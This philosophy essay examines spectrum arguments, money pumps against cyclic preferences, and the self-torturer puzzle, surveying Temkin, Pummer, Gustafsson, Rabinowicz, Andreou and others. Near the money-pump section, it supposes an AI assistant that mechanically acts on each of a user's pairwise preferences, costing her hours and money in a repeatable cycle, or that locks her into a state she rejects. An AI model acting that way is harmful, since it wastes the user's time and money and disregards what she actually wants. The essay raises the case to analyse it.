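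This is hard to reconcile with the reason for accepting the steps, that enough extra time makes up for a slight drop in intensity. Pummer thinks that if this holds when we compare two neighbouring pains, it should also hold when we compare each of them with the agony. Some length of hangnail pain would then be worse than the agony, and he again reaches this result without assuming transitivity. He concludes that the spectrum argument provides at most a weak reason to reject transitivity, since the judgments that conflict with it are hard to hold together even without it.

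A follower of Temkin could answer that extra time may make up for intensity in one comparison but not in another, which is what comparison-dependence means. Pummer replies that his principle covers only slight differences, and that many people would find it plausible even if they had doubts about transitivity in general. He is weighing intuitions, so his argument will persuade only people who find this one stronger than those behind the cycle.

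The sudden change between 12 and 11 follows from the judgment that no length of hangnail is worse than the agony, together with the fact that longer agony is worse. It does not depend on anyone's view of transitivity, so defenders of transitivity who keep that judgment face the same problem as Temkin.

### Is a spectrum argument a sorites?

Many philosophers suspect that a spectrum argument is really a sorites and that vagueness explains what is wrong with it. Temkin, Rachels and Derek Parfit, whose work on population ethics inspired much of this debate, reply that the two arguments differ in form. Each step of a sorites is supposed to make no difference, whereas each step of a spectrum argument is supposed to make things better or worse. Temkin adds that the two also differ in direction. In a row of people who are each a millimetre shorter than the last, it may be puzzling where the tall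 people stop, but heights do keep falling along the row. In the pain spectrum, every change is supposed to be for the worse, yet the series ends with something no worse than the pain at the start.

Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, answers with a spectrum argument that clearly fails because of vagueness. He considers a series of pleasures, starting with an ecstatic one, in which each is twice as long as the one before and slightly less intense. He says that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and contains more pleasure in total. Each pleasure seems to outdo the one before, since a slight drop in intensity should not turn ecstasy into something else. But the final pleasure is barely noticeable, so it is never ecstatic and does not outdo the first. The only thing wrong with this argument is that "ecstatic" is vague. Yet each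 step is supposed to make a difference, and in the direction that Temkin considers wrong for a sorites, so neither feature shows that vagueness is irrelevant.

Thomas shows how one theory of vagueness, supervaluationism, would explain the appeal of the steps. On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Suppose there are 20 acceptable places to draw the line between ecstatic and other pleasures. Wherever we draw it, exactly one step fails, so the steps never all hold together. But each individual step holds for at least 19 of the 20 places, which is close enough to true to look right.

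"Worse than" could be vague in a similar way, since it may be vague how intensity and duration weigh against each other. Nebel tentatively favours this kind of answer and compares it with health. A slight rise in blood sugar doesn't seem to make a healthy person unhealthy if another measure of their health improves a lot, but after enough rises they are no longer healthy, even if every other measure is perfect. Thomas claims only that supporters of a spectrum argument cannot rule out vagueness by pointing to the argument's form, not that vagueness explains every such argument.

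Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, accepts that spectrum and sorites arguments may be close enough in form but objects that their content differs. When it is unclear whether some grains make a heap, "heap" and "not a heap" are two descriptions of the same sand, with nothing more to find out. Whether one outcome is better than another does not seem to be just a choice between descriptions. Vagueness also does not remove the hypersensitivity. It may be indeterminate whether the answer changes between 12 and 11 or between 9 and 8, but a slight difference still has an enormous effect somewhere. Pummer compares this to a hundred worlds that are alike in every natural respect, of which 99 are very good and one is not good at all. Adding that it is indeterminate which one is the exception would hardly help.

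### Neighbours that cannot be ranked

The chain of steps also breaks if some neighbouring pains are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. This is compatible with transitivity. If K is incommensurable with J, then K is not worse than J, so we cannot use transitivity to compare the later pains with the earlier ones.

Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, agree that this blocks the argument, as does saying that it is indeterminate which of two neighbours is worse. But they find that when the two ends of the series are radically unequal, as they typically are, the incommensurability or indeterminacy has to be radical too. The pain spectrum shows why this is a problem. Suppose a pain at level 12 lasts a thousand years. A day at 11 is clearly less bad, and we might be unable to rank a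 few thousand years at 11 against it. But to keep the judgment about the hangnail, there must be some level at which a slightly milder pain would not be worse even if it lasted a trillion times as long. Otherwise, the chain would lead all the way to a hangnail that was worse than agony.

Incommensurability also doesn't explain, on its own, why the steps look so clear. If neither of two pains is worse, it is odd that nearly everyone judges the longer one worse. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) suggest, for a series of populations, that some members are only "almost better" than the ones before. Unlike "better than", "almost better than" is not transitive, so a series of such steps can end with something that is not better at all. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, says that rational people who consider two options incommensurate may reasonably stay with the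 one they have. So someone can turn down a step without thinking it would make things worse.

Nebel's mixed lives are also a problem for this approach. It seems that if one life is bad and a comparable life is not, the bad one is worse. Suppose that in the series that starts with a bad life and ends with a good one, each life is either worse than the one before or cannot be ranked against it. The second life must then be bad, since otherwise it would be better than the first. By the same reasoning, every later life is bad, including the one with three years of ecstasy, which seemed good.

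### Accepting where the series leads

The remaining option is to keep transitivity and all the steps, and to accept that 33 million years of a hangnail are worse than a year of agony. If badness is intensity multiplied by duration, A scores 27 and Z scores about 67 million. This view doesn't require small differences to have sudden effects, because enough extra time can always make up for a slight drop in intensity.

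The best-known version of this choice comes from population ethics. Suppose that ten billion people have excellent lives. A larger population whose lives are slightly less good seems better, and so does a still larger one whose lives are slightly less good again. The series ends with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that this last population is better than the original ten billion. Some philosophers accept the claim. Others reject every step because they deny that adding people with good lives makes an outcome better. The same reply doesn't work for the pains, because it is very hard to deny that a longer pain is worse.

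People who accept the conclusion usually argue that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. Pummer lists Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, among the philosophers who argue this. Nobody can imagine 33 million years, and a person who tries may imagine a few tedious months instead. Accepting the conclusion also makes more sense here than it would in a sorites. Anyone who says that a single grain is a heap has misunderstood the word "heap", but many people who understand "worse than" think that enough hangnails are worse than torture. Pummer ends *Sorites on What Matters* by saying that solutions that avoid the repugnant conclusions are much less plausible than most of us would like to think.

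### Whose judgment is wrong?

Rachels thinks that the judgments about the steps and the destination are both right, and that the mistake is to expect them to fit a ranking. Philosophers who limit the importance of duration think that some step judgments are false. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity* also argues that some are false, and attributes the error to the shortcut that Voorhoeve and Binmore described, which here leads people to ignore intensity. If the problem is vagueness, at least one step judgment is wrong, but there may be no fact about which. If it is incommensurability, some step judgments mistakenly rank two outcomes that have no ranking. If enough hangnails are worse than agony, the step judgments are right and the mistake is to reject the destination.

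Nadia's case is easier than the pain spectrum in two ways. First, the main reason to doubt the judgment about the hangnail is that nobody can picture 33 million years, but Nadia can easily picture a week in which the assistant runs all ten activities. Second, her handovers are bigger changes than a single point of pain intensity, and it isn't strange that giving up her letters to friends would be a far greater loss to her than giving up the bills. She can therefore reject one of the steps without the hypersensitivity that Pummer objects to. If what is better for Nadia is transitive, these differences make it more likely that she is wrong about one or more of the handovers than about state 10.

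## What money pumps show about cyclic preferences

Philosophers disagree about which judgments in a spectrum argument are mistaken. Money-pump arguments are meant to avoid that disagreement. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that leaves them with what they had at the start but less money. Anyone with cyclic preferences seems vulnerable to such a series, however reasonable each preference looks on its own. If so, there may be something wrong with the cycle even if nobody can say which judgment is mistaken.

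### Three contracts and a dean

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells the first published example of a money pump, from 1955. Suppose Omar has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also give him an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Omar prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he gets a more prestigious post for only $500 less. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for prestige. The dean knows this and charges $20 for each change of contract.

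| Trade | Omar gives up | Omar gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

Omar now has the contract he began with and $60 less, and the dean can offer him C again.

The pump works only if Omar wants each change enough to pay $20 for it. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least something small to get it, so if $20 is too much for Omar, he might still pay a cent. Instead of money, he could give up time, effort or anything else he would rather keep.

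The same trick works on Nadia if she can reverse the handovers. Suppose she pays $5 to set up each of ten handovers, $50 in total. She prefers state 0 to state 10, so she pays another $5 to take all ten activities back. She is then in state 0 again with $55 less.

### Why nobody pumps the self-torturer

Suppose Alice could go back from setting 1,000 to 0 by giving back her $10 million, and she was desperate enough to pay another $100 from her savings. She would then be at 0 with $100 less than she had at the start. She would still prefer setting 1 with another $10,000 to staying at 0, so she would begin again.

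Quinn's rules prevent this because every advance is permanent. Alice goes up the dial once and stays at the top. The philosopher Andreou points out that Alice is not in a money pump, because she cannot buy back a setting she has passed. We need another explanation of why she should not follow her preferences all the way up. The same is true of Nadia if her handovers are hard to undo, perhaps because her friends have stopped writing to her.

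### Does it help to see the trades coming?

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees where the trades are leading can refuse them, and "need not act as if he wore blinders". This objection is serious because losing money to someone who knows more than you do does not show that you are irrational. A convincing money pump therefore has to work on people who know every offer in advance.

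Suppose Omar knows that the dean will make the three offers in order and will stop as soon as he refuses one. He can use backward induction, which means working out what he would choose at the last decision, then at the one before, and so on. If he reached the last offer, he would accept it, because he prefers A to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A at a total cost of $60, while refusing it would leave him with C for $20. He prefers the latter, so he would refuse. Accepting the first offer would then leave him with C for $20, which he prefers to keeping his original contract, A, for free, so he makes only that trade.

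Wlodek Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that backward induction stops the money pump, but two years later he found a pump that it does not stop. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), he makes the exploiter persistent. In Omar's case, the dean makes exactly three offers, and if Omar refuses one, the dean repeats it. The result depends only on how many offers Omar accepts.

| Offers accepted | Omar ends with |
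|---|---|
| 0 | A, for nothing |
| 1 | C, for $20 |
| 2 | B, for $40 |
| 3 | A, for $60 |

Omar prefers each row to the one above it, but he also prefers the first row to the last. He will accept the final offer, because one more trade is always an improvement. Refusing the second offer would therefore only leave him with one fewer trade in total, and he prefers one more, so he accepts that offer too. The same reasoning applies to the first offer, and he ends up paying $60 for the contract he already had. He would do better to refuse all three offers, but he knows that he would not refuse the later ones.

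### A pump that assumes less

Critics of backward induction say it requires people to trust themselves too much. In Rabinowicz's pump, Omar has to assume that he would choose rationally even after making a mistake. Suppose he instead thinks that if he accepted the first offer, he would foolishly refuse the next two and be left with C for $20, but that if he refused it, he would accept the next two and get B for $40. He prefers B, so he should refuse. Accepting would then be a mistake, and he expects to choose foolishly only after making it. These expectations are consistent, and it is hard to see why they would be irrational.

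*A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty, 2014) describes a money pump that doesn't rely on predictions. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. For a small fee each time, a seller offers to swap her vanilla for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla. Jones prefers to accept each swap whatever she does about the others, and after all three she again has one pint of each flavour, but less money. The pump works only if the goods come in units, her preferences don't depend on how many units she has, and accepting one swap doesn't influence whether she accepts the next. It can't be used on Nadia, because she can be in only one state at a time.

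*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a pump without these restrictions. Omar again starts with A and knows about all three offers, but now accepting an offer ends the series, while refusing it leads to the next.

| Offer | If Omar accepts | If Omar refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 to keep A | A, for $20 | The dean offers B |
| Swap A for B | B, for nothing | The dean offers C |
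| Swap A for C | C, for nothing | A, for nothing |

At the last fork, Omar would take C, because he prefers it to A. The middle fork is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and he would take B. The first fork is then a choice between A for $20 and B for nothing. He prefers A even at that price, so he pays $20 to keep a contract that was already his. He knows he wouldn't refuse all three offers, which is the only way to keep it for nothing.

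Here Omar does not need to predict how he would behave after a mistake. Suppose refusing to pay the $20 is not a mistake. He then reaches the offer of B with no reason to distrust himself. If refusing B were not a mistake either, he would reach the offer of C and take it. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B would be a mistake, and he would take B. Since he prefers A for $20 to B for nothing, refusing to pay was a mistake. Rabinowicz had used a similar series in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, but the person there only passes up free money and loses none of their own.

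The losses can be large. Suppose Omar would pay one cent more for an option he prefers, however much he is already paying. The dean could first ask for $1,000,000.02 to let him keep A. If Omar refuses, the dean offers B, then C, then A again, and so on, lowering the price by one cent each time until it reaches zero. Omar prefers each offer to the next, so he accepts the first one and pays over a million dollars.

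A longer version works on Nadia. She is in state 0, and someone asks her to pay $5 to stay there. If she refuses, she can move to state 10, and if she refuses that, to state 9, and so on down to state 1. At the last offer, she would choose state 1 over state 0. At the offer before that, she would choose state 2 because she prefers it to state 1. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, up to state 10. Her first choice is therefore between paying $5 to stay in state 0 and moving to state 10, and she pays.

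### From a sure loss to a charge of irrationality

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether such a loss shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. In his 2022 book, Gustafsson concludes that it does, for cycles of any length. Besides the claim that people would pay something for what they prefer, his argument needs five assumptions:

1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could keep for nothing.
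2. What it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen, not on earlier plans or lost opportunities.
3. People who have made no mistakes choose rationally and expect to go on doing so.
4. If a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in any possible situation, it is irrational in every situation.
5. The series of offers is possible.

The fourth assumption is a reply to people who say they will never meet anyone like the dean. Gustafsson thinks someone's rationality should not depend on luck, including the luck of never meeting an exploiter. The assumption also extends his verdict to Alice. Quinn's rules protect her from a pump, but other rules would not, and Gustafsson dismisses the case because her preferences are cyclic. A defender of Quinn could reply that Gustafsson condemns Alice for what she would do on a different device, when the puzzle is what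 she should do on this one.

Rabinowicz accepts that exploiters can take advantage of cyclic preferences but doubts that this makes them irrational. Preferences and beliefs can be sensible because a person has good grounds for them, even if they sometimes lead to a loss. His example is someone who fears brainwashing. Suppose Rosa thinks there is a one in five chance that she will be brainwashed by tomorrow into believing that a certain theory is only 50% likely to be true. She now considers it 75% likely, and would still do so if she learned that the brainwashing was going to happen. A bookmaker sells her two bets at prices she considers fair:

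- For $1, she gets $5 if the brainwashing happens.
- For $15, she gets a ticket worth $20 if the theory is true, with a full refund if the brainwashing does not happen.

If there is no brainwashing, Rosa loses the $1. If there is, she gains $4 on the first bet, but then thinks the ticket is worth only $10 and sells it back at that price, losing $5. She is $1 worse off either way. Refusing today's bets would not protect her if the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer anyway and adds a few cents to each bet to make it attractive. Yet she has good reason to distrust her future opinion. Rabinowicz admits that the comparison is imperfect, because Omar does not expect his judgment to get worse. The example shows that a sure loss is not always a sign of irrationality, but it does not justify Omar's cycle.

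### A person who keeps to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen recommended resolute choice, which means keeping to an earlier plan even when one now prefers to depart from it. A resolute Omar compares all the possible results at the start, picks one and carries out the plan that leads to it. He would never pick A for $60, or even A for $20, when he could have A for nothing. If he plans to refuse every offer and does so, the dean gets no money from him.

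This requires Omar to choose one result from the whole set, even though, for each result, there is another he prefers. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the person still sees at least one option in it as worth choosing, and vicious if not. If the cycle is vicious, even a resolute person has no plan to stick to.

Gustafsson argues that resoluteness does not rescue cyclic preferences. Suppose Omar has refused the first two offers in the 2020 pump, and the dean offers him C. He prefers C to A, all things considered, so refusing would go against his own preference. If his plan has changed what he prefers, and he had to replace his old preferences to avoid a loss, Gustafsson thinks the argument against the old ones has succeeded. It doesn't help if Omar hates falling for money pumps, either. By the time the dean offers C, he can no longer fall for this one, so he would take C. He can predict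 this at the start, and Gustafsson thinks it is then irrational to mind paying for A just because he could in theory have had it for nothing.

Rabinowicz, by contrast, thinks people can be resolute and often benefit from it, but that rationality does not require it. He sees resoluteness as a kind of self-control that people have to different degrees and can improve with practice. He compares a person over time to a married couple with shared money. Suppose the wife prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, and Paris to Oslo, while the husband prefers Oslo to Rome. They have booked Paris. A travel agent charges the wife to change to Rome, then the husband to change to Oslo, then the wife to change back to Paris. They have lost money and still have the holiday they started with, though neither has cyclic preferences and each acted sensibly. Rabinowicz thinks it would be good if they coordinated,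 but he does not think either is irrational for failing to. He takes the same view of one person's decisions at different times.

Gustafsson's reply to a similar comparison applies here. The couple lose money because they disagree, but Omar has the same preferences throughout and remembers everything he has done, so he ought to be able to coordinate with himself. His losses are harder to excuse than the couple's, because his cyclic preferences are the only obstacle to coordination. Whether he has a good enough reason to keep to a plan when he would rather depart from it is a separate question.

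### Preferring a state is not an instruction to move to it

The forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* questions how preferences should guide action. Suppose a person at A prefers C to A and A to B, but can reach C only through B. It makes sense for them to move to B, although they like it less than A. A preference between two states, like Nadia's between two places to stop, does not mean that a person should always move to the one they prefer.

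On this view, a pump that relies on Omar accepting every attractive trade shows only that he fails to plan, and the same failure would hurt someone whose preferences were orderly. Andreou similarly thinks money pumps show that people should not always follow their preferences among the options in front of them, rather than that cyclic preferences are irrational.

This is a good objection to the basic pump. It is less effective against the 2020 pump, in which Omar plans ahead and still pays. Anyone defending his preferences has to explain how he should plan, and backward induction was one attempt. A footnote in the post acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that the real problem with cyclic preferences may be that they give a planner no definite goal.

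Commenters on the post also pointed out that paying to go round in a circle can be reasonable. One described a person who likes green shirts at weekends and red shirts on weekdays, and who pays $1 every Saturday and every Monday to switch. That person spends $2 a week and always returns to the same shirt, but gets what they want each day. They would be paying for nothing if they instead had a voucher for a red shirt next Monday, swapped it for yellow, swapped that for green, and then paid $1 to get the red one back, because all three preferences would be about the same Monday. An observer who sees only the payments and the colours could not tell whether someone was being money-pumped or just enjoyed variety.

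### Which preference should go?

Even if Gustafsson is right, a money pump does not show which preference a person should give up. Omar can remove the cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences. If he decides that A is better than C, his ranking is A, B, C. If he decides that B is better than A, it is B, C, A, and if he decides that C is better than B, it is C, A, B. The dean could not pump him if he held any of these rankings, but each puts a different contract first.

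Nadia has eleven preferences in her cycle, and reversing any one of them would break it. Any of the eleven states could come out best, depending on which preference she reverses. State 10 does if she decides that it is better than state 0 after all, state 0 does if she decides that the first handover is a mistake, and state 6 does if she reverses her view of the seventh handover. The threat of a pump gives her no reason to choose one of these corrections over another, so she has to look at the activities themselves.

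### Losing money and ending up somewhere bad

Omar's loss is easy to recognise because he has the same contract and $60 less, and his preference for more money is not part of his cycle. Alice, by contrast, is worse off at setting 1,000 only if she is right to prefer setting 0, which is one of the preferences that make up her cycle.

Someone could therefore accept the argument against Omar but deny that Alice has made a mistake. Andreou quotes the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who argued in 2010 that if her preferences really are intransitive, she should go all the way to the top. She prefers the result of each advance to where she was before it, so on his view none of them has made her worse off. Andreou disagrees with his reasoning. But even if MacIntosh is right about Alice, he cannot say the same of Omar, who has lost $60 and gained nothing.

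Gustafsson also distinguishes paying for nothing from ending up with less than one could have had. Suppose a person receives an endless series of offers, each worth more money than the last, and keeps the gains only if they stop at some point. If they never stop, they have to return everything and pay a fee. Wherever they stop, they would have had more money by stopping one offer later. Wanting more money is not irrational, so ending up with less than one could have had cannot always be a sign of irrationality.

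People whose preferences contain no cycle can also end up somewhere they reject, as Nadia would if her values were orderly but her forecasts were bad. Nobody could run a money pump on her then, because her preferences would never lead her to pay to return to where she started if she knew she would leave again.

### A loss that nobody intends

A money pump does not need an exploiter like the dean, who wants Omar's money. Dougherty suggests imagining the ice-cream seller as a kindly old man who only wants people to have the flavour they like. He lets customers decide how little to pay and accepts a token sum. His customer Jones still ends up with the ice cream she started with and less money.

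An AI assistant could do the same to Nadia if it treated each of her pairwise preferences as permission to act. Suppose every change takes an hour of her time, because she has to find passwords and explain how she likes things done. Over a few days, before she has enjoyed much of the extra free time, the assistant repeatedly asks whether she would prefer the next state, and makes the change each time she says yes. In state 10 it asks whether she would rather be in state 0. She says yes, and it gives everything back. She has spent eleven hours on changes she said she preferred, and she is back where she started. Her answers have not changed, so the assistant can start again.

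Nadia's loss would not show that she is irrational. The arguments against Omar depend on his knowing every offer in advance, but Nadia may see only one at a time. The assistant might have the only record of the whole series, and it could still cause the loss if it never used that record.

An assistant that plans ahead could also waste her money if it took all eleven of her preferences as its goals. Given the series of offers that starts with a $5 charge for staying in state 0, it would work backwards, as Omar did, and pay.

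Giving the assistant a consistent ranking would prevent both losses, but the assistant might not take Nadia where she wants to go. If it ranked state 10 highest and state 0 lowest, nobody could money-pump it, but it would take her to state 10 and keep her there.

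## How a person can rationally stop partway

Chappell's answer to the self-torturer was that some of Alice's step preferences are mistaken. If she is instead right to prefer every setting to the one before it, and also right to prefer 0 to 1,000, she still has to decide each week whether to turn the dial. It is fairly clear that she should, as White says, advance at least a few times and stop before the pain gets too bad. It is much harder to explain why stopping is reasonable when she would prefer to take one more step.

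### Why every stopping point looks wrong

Suppose an option is permissible only if no available alternative would satisfy Alice's preferences better. If she stops anywhere below 1,000, she would have preferred to stop one setting later. If she stops at 1,000, she would have preferred to stay at 0. Portmore, following Carlson, notes that this rule makes all 1,001 settings impermissible.

Looking ahead doesn't help Alice decide. As with Nadia's first offer, there is an argument for accepting, since Alice would rather stop at 1 than at 0, and an argument for refusing, since accepting every offer for the same reason would take her to 1,000.

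One argument judges the step by what Alice could do afterwards, and the other by what she would do. Portmore rejects both. He counters the second by imagining a man who would stop at 50 if he resolved to, but who won't make that resolution and so would continue to the top if he advanced. This man ought to advance and resolve to stop at 50, and his carelessness doesn't make it right for him to stay at 0.

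### What is wrong with the top setting?

MacIntosh (2010), in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, concludes that nothing is wrong with it for anyone whose preferences really are intransitive. He is answering Andreou, who used Alice as a model of people who keep putting off something important. MacIntosh thinks Alice's story makes sense only if her preferences are transitive and not at all vague, and that if she goes too far in that case, she is simply weak-willed.

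Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that some of Alice's attitudes concern more than pairs of settings. If she could choose one setting from the whole dial, she would never choose 1,000, yet her pairwise preferences lead her there. A defender of MacIntosh could answer that whichever setting she chose, she would prefer some other, so 1,000 is no different from the rest.

This is close to what Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, considers the real difficulty. Andreou calls it misleading to say, as people usually do, that Alice's choices are puzzling because they take her to an option that serves her preferences worse than the one she started with. If Alice is permitted to stop at 300, she is permitted to end up with an option that serves her preferences worse than 301 would have. So preferring 0 to 1,000 can't be enough to make 1,000 the wrong place to end up. She also can't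 say that 1,000 is near the bottom of her ranking, because a cycle has no bottom.

Andreou's solution is that people also appraise options as terrible, acceptable and so on, without comparing them with other options. Alice can find life at 1,000 terrible and life at 300 acceptable, whatever else is on offer. Raffman had observed that two colour patches can seem to belong to different categories when people see them one at a time, but to the same category when they see them side by side. Similarly, Alice might find 500 acceptable and 501 unacceptable when she considers each alone, but see no difference worth $10,000 when she compares them. Her appraisal could then justify refusing an advance that she prefers.

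It is less clear how appraisals justify stopping at 300 if 301 is acceptable too. Perhaps any acceptable setting is good enough, and Alice needs no further reason to stop. But someone who thinks her preferences still matter when she chooses between acceptable settings will ask why she turns down $10,000.

### The same offer, alone and in a series

Tenenbaum and Raffman think an account of stopping has to treat a single offer differently from a series of offers. Their example is Barry, whose back hurts about as much as the device would at the last setting he could reasonably accept. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection of a drug that will make his back worse by an amount he cannot notice. Many injections would leave him in agony, but he can trust the researchers to give him only one, so it seems reasonable for him to accept.

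They call the underlying principle "non-segmentation". When Alice faces the whole series, she must stop before the last setting. When she faces a single choice between two neighbouring settings and expects no others, she may, and perhaps must, take the higher one. Standard theory can't accept both claims, because it treats a choice between two settings as the same choice whether or not more offers follow. White says defenders of the theory therefore have to reject the principle. They would tell Barry to refuse the injection if its harm really does outweigh what he gains from it, just as Chappell's scale implies that Alice should refuse the last offer from Budolfson's technician.

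Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a self-torturer with amnesia. Each week he forgets the earlier weeks, believes with good reason that an accident caused his pain, and expects no further offers. He turns the dial every time and ends up in agony, but none of his choices seems unreasonable given what he knew. Alice makes the same choices and does seem irrational, because she knows about the series of offers. But she can refuse every later offer, so we need to explain how knowing about them could give her a reason to refuse this one.

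### Keeping to a plan

Quinn thinks Alice should decide at the start where to stop. If her plan is reasonable and correctly anticipates everything relevant, including what she will later prefer, it "still binds" when the time comes. Suppose she plans to stop at 300. When she gets there she will want to go on to 301, but she knew that when she made the plan, so wanting to continue gives her no new reason to revise it. She would have a new reason if the current turned out to be damaging her heart.

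Alice can choose the number by comparing settings that are further apart instead of neighbouring ones. Carlson developed this idea of Quinn's into a rule. Suppose she considers only 0, 50, 100 and so on, and she prefers 300 to every earlier setting on this list. Suppose also that she definitely likes 350 less than one of those earlier settings, and no higher setting does better. She should then plan to stop at 300. Carlson tells her to space the settings as closely as she can while still finding a clear reversal.

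Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that it is always irrational to depart from such a plan. Suppose Alice plans to stop at 25, changes her mind when she gets there, and stops at 26. She has more money than she planned, the pain feels the same, and she prefers the result. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that she should keep to her plan because, if she abandons it, she can expect to slide all the way to the top and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has every reason to expect to stop before the pain becomes unbearable, even after changing her mind once.

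Portmore defends the plan without predicting a slide. In his version, Alice has resolved to stop at 50, and he accepts that stopping at 51 would satisfy her preferences better. But he denies that she therefore ought to stop at 51, because a person ought to do the best available act only if she can do it without responding badly to her reasons. He compares this to a person who reads that people who take vitamins tend to live longer. The belief that vitamins are the cause might be true and useful, but the person ought not to form it if the only way to do so is to confuse correlation with causation.

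Alice could reach 51 by accidentally knocking the dial, but she can't choose to do that. Otherwise, she can get there only by reconsidering her resolution. She made it because she expected to be tempted by another $10,000, and that temptation is now her only reason to reconsider. Portmore thinks it is irrational to give up a resolution because of the inclination it was meant to resist, as long as the resolution was reasonable to make and nothing relevant has changed. A change in how she ranks her options would be relevant.

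He supports this principle mainly by its intuitive appeal. He concedes that if Alice could take a pill that would make her move to 51 and stay there, she should take it, because the result would be better and taking the pill is not the same as giving in to temptation. This concession is awkward because someone could then offer her a similar pill at 51, and another at 52. To avoid the top, she would also have to resolve not to take pills.

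### When there was no plan

White points out that abandoning a plan can't be the whole explanation of what goes wrong. Imagine a man who never decides where to stop. He assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, but he takes the money every week and ends up at setting 1,000. He has plainly gone wrong without abandoning any plan. His mistake can't just be that he failed to make one, because another man could also fail to plan and still avoid the main mistake by stopping at a sensible setting.

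Portmore's view can explain the difference between the two men. It requires a person to make a resolution only when going further without one risks passing every setting that they prefer both to 0 and to 1,000. The man who stopped in time may never have needed a resolution, but the other man did, and he was wrong to advance in each week after he should have made it.

White prefers not to require that Alice actually made a plan. He thinks she should choose as if she had made a reasonable one at the start. She may advance only if the step would have been part of such a plan, and he tentatively uses Carlson's rule to decide which plans are reasonable. If the stopping point under that rule is 300, she should not move to 301, even if she has never thought about where to stop. The view also fits non-segmentation, because if her only options had been 799 and 800, it would have been reasonable to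 plan on 800.

To show how a plan nobody made could matter, White imagines that you have promised to pick up some milk on your way home. If the shop closes early, you don't have to go out of your way to find another. But if it closes while you are at the pub with friends, you should walk to the late-night market. You did nothing wrong by going to the pub, but you can't use the inconvenience as an excuse, because you have to answer for the whole evening and not only for your last decision. In the same way, if Alice turns the dial from 399 to 400, she has to answer for going from 0 to 400.

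White applies this only when a person could have foreseen the choices and nothing unexpected has happened since. In most ordinary decisions, the imaginary plan makes no difference. Someone deciding whether to make coffee before walking the dog has the same reasons now as they would have had the night before.

Portmore objects that this doesn't explain why the imaginary plan should matter to Alice. If she is at 900 and cares only about money and pain, she may not care whether 901 would have fitted a plan that was reasonable years ago. White answers that she is responsible for the whole course of action, which requires her to consider more than which of her present options she prefers. His rule also becomes less useful once she has gone too far. He is not sure whether it would have been more unreasonable to plan on 998 or on 999, and he accepts that if there is no answer, her original options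 no longer determine what she should do.

### Projects that no single step defeats

Tenenbaum and Raffman explain stopping without appealing to any plan, real or imaginary. They say many of our aims are vague projects, which take many actions to complete but have no exact point at which they succeed or fail. Suppose you are writing a book, and you put down the newspaper to go back to work. You could have read one more article and still finished the book, but if you always read one more, you would never finish it.

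If you need milk and your route passes seven shops, you can skip the first six, but then you have to stop at the seventh. When you are writing a book, there is no similar last moment at which you have to type another sentence. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that the project requires you to do enough writing over the whole period, and permits you to write at a particular moment even if you would prefer to do something else. Someone who never does enough is irrational, although none of their individual choices was irrational.

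On their view, Alice has two vague projects, living a relatively pain-free life and making enough money. The first permits her to refuse an advance that she prefers, and the second prevents her from refusing them all. She may stop at any setting where both projects go acceptably well, and there is no best one. She doesn't need a method for choosing the setting, just as people who take a break from an important memo to browse the web usually stop in time to finish it without having decided on the exact second. Barry, however, will get only one offer. His hope of a relatively pain-free life doesn't depend on repeatedly refusing offers like it, so it doesn't permit him to refuse this one.

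White thinks Tenenbaum and Raffman say too little about when these permissions apply. Suppose you are writing an article in your office when a nearby power plant starts leaking radiation. Staying will probably shorten your life considerably, and you can easily finish the article at home. Typing is part of a vague project, but it would be absurd to stay and type. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that there are limits, since they don't think you may go on typing while someone you love is in a burning building.

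The obvious limit is that you should not give up a large benefit to one project for something that makes no real difference to any other. Under this limit, you should leave the office. Unfortunately, Alice should also turn the dial every week, because each time she refused, she would give up $10,000 to avoid an increase that makes no real difference to whether her life is relatively free of pain.

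### Do these projects need special permissions?

One of Elson's two objections to Tenenbaum and Raffman is that most vague projects give us no reason to depart from standard theory. He discusses a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills. One stone never seems to determine whether the pile is big enough to be a cairn, so it always seems better to wait a little longer, and he never starts.

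Elson makes the case precise to show what has gone wrong. A cairn takes exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 points if the shepherd finishes it by nightfall, ten hours away. Each stone takes half an hour to move, during which he misses a television episode worth 4 points. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then start building, for a net gain of 140 points. Waiting is better until then, but if he waits any longer, he can't finish by nightfall. If the number of stones in a cairn is vague, so is the time he has to start, but it is still false that waiting is always better, so waiting all day was never rational under standard theory.

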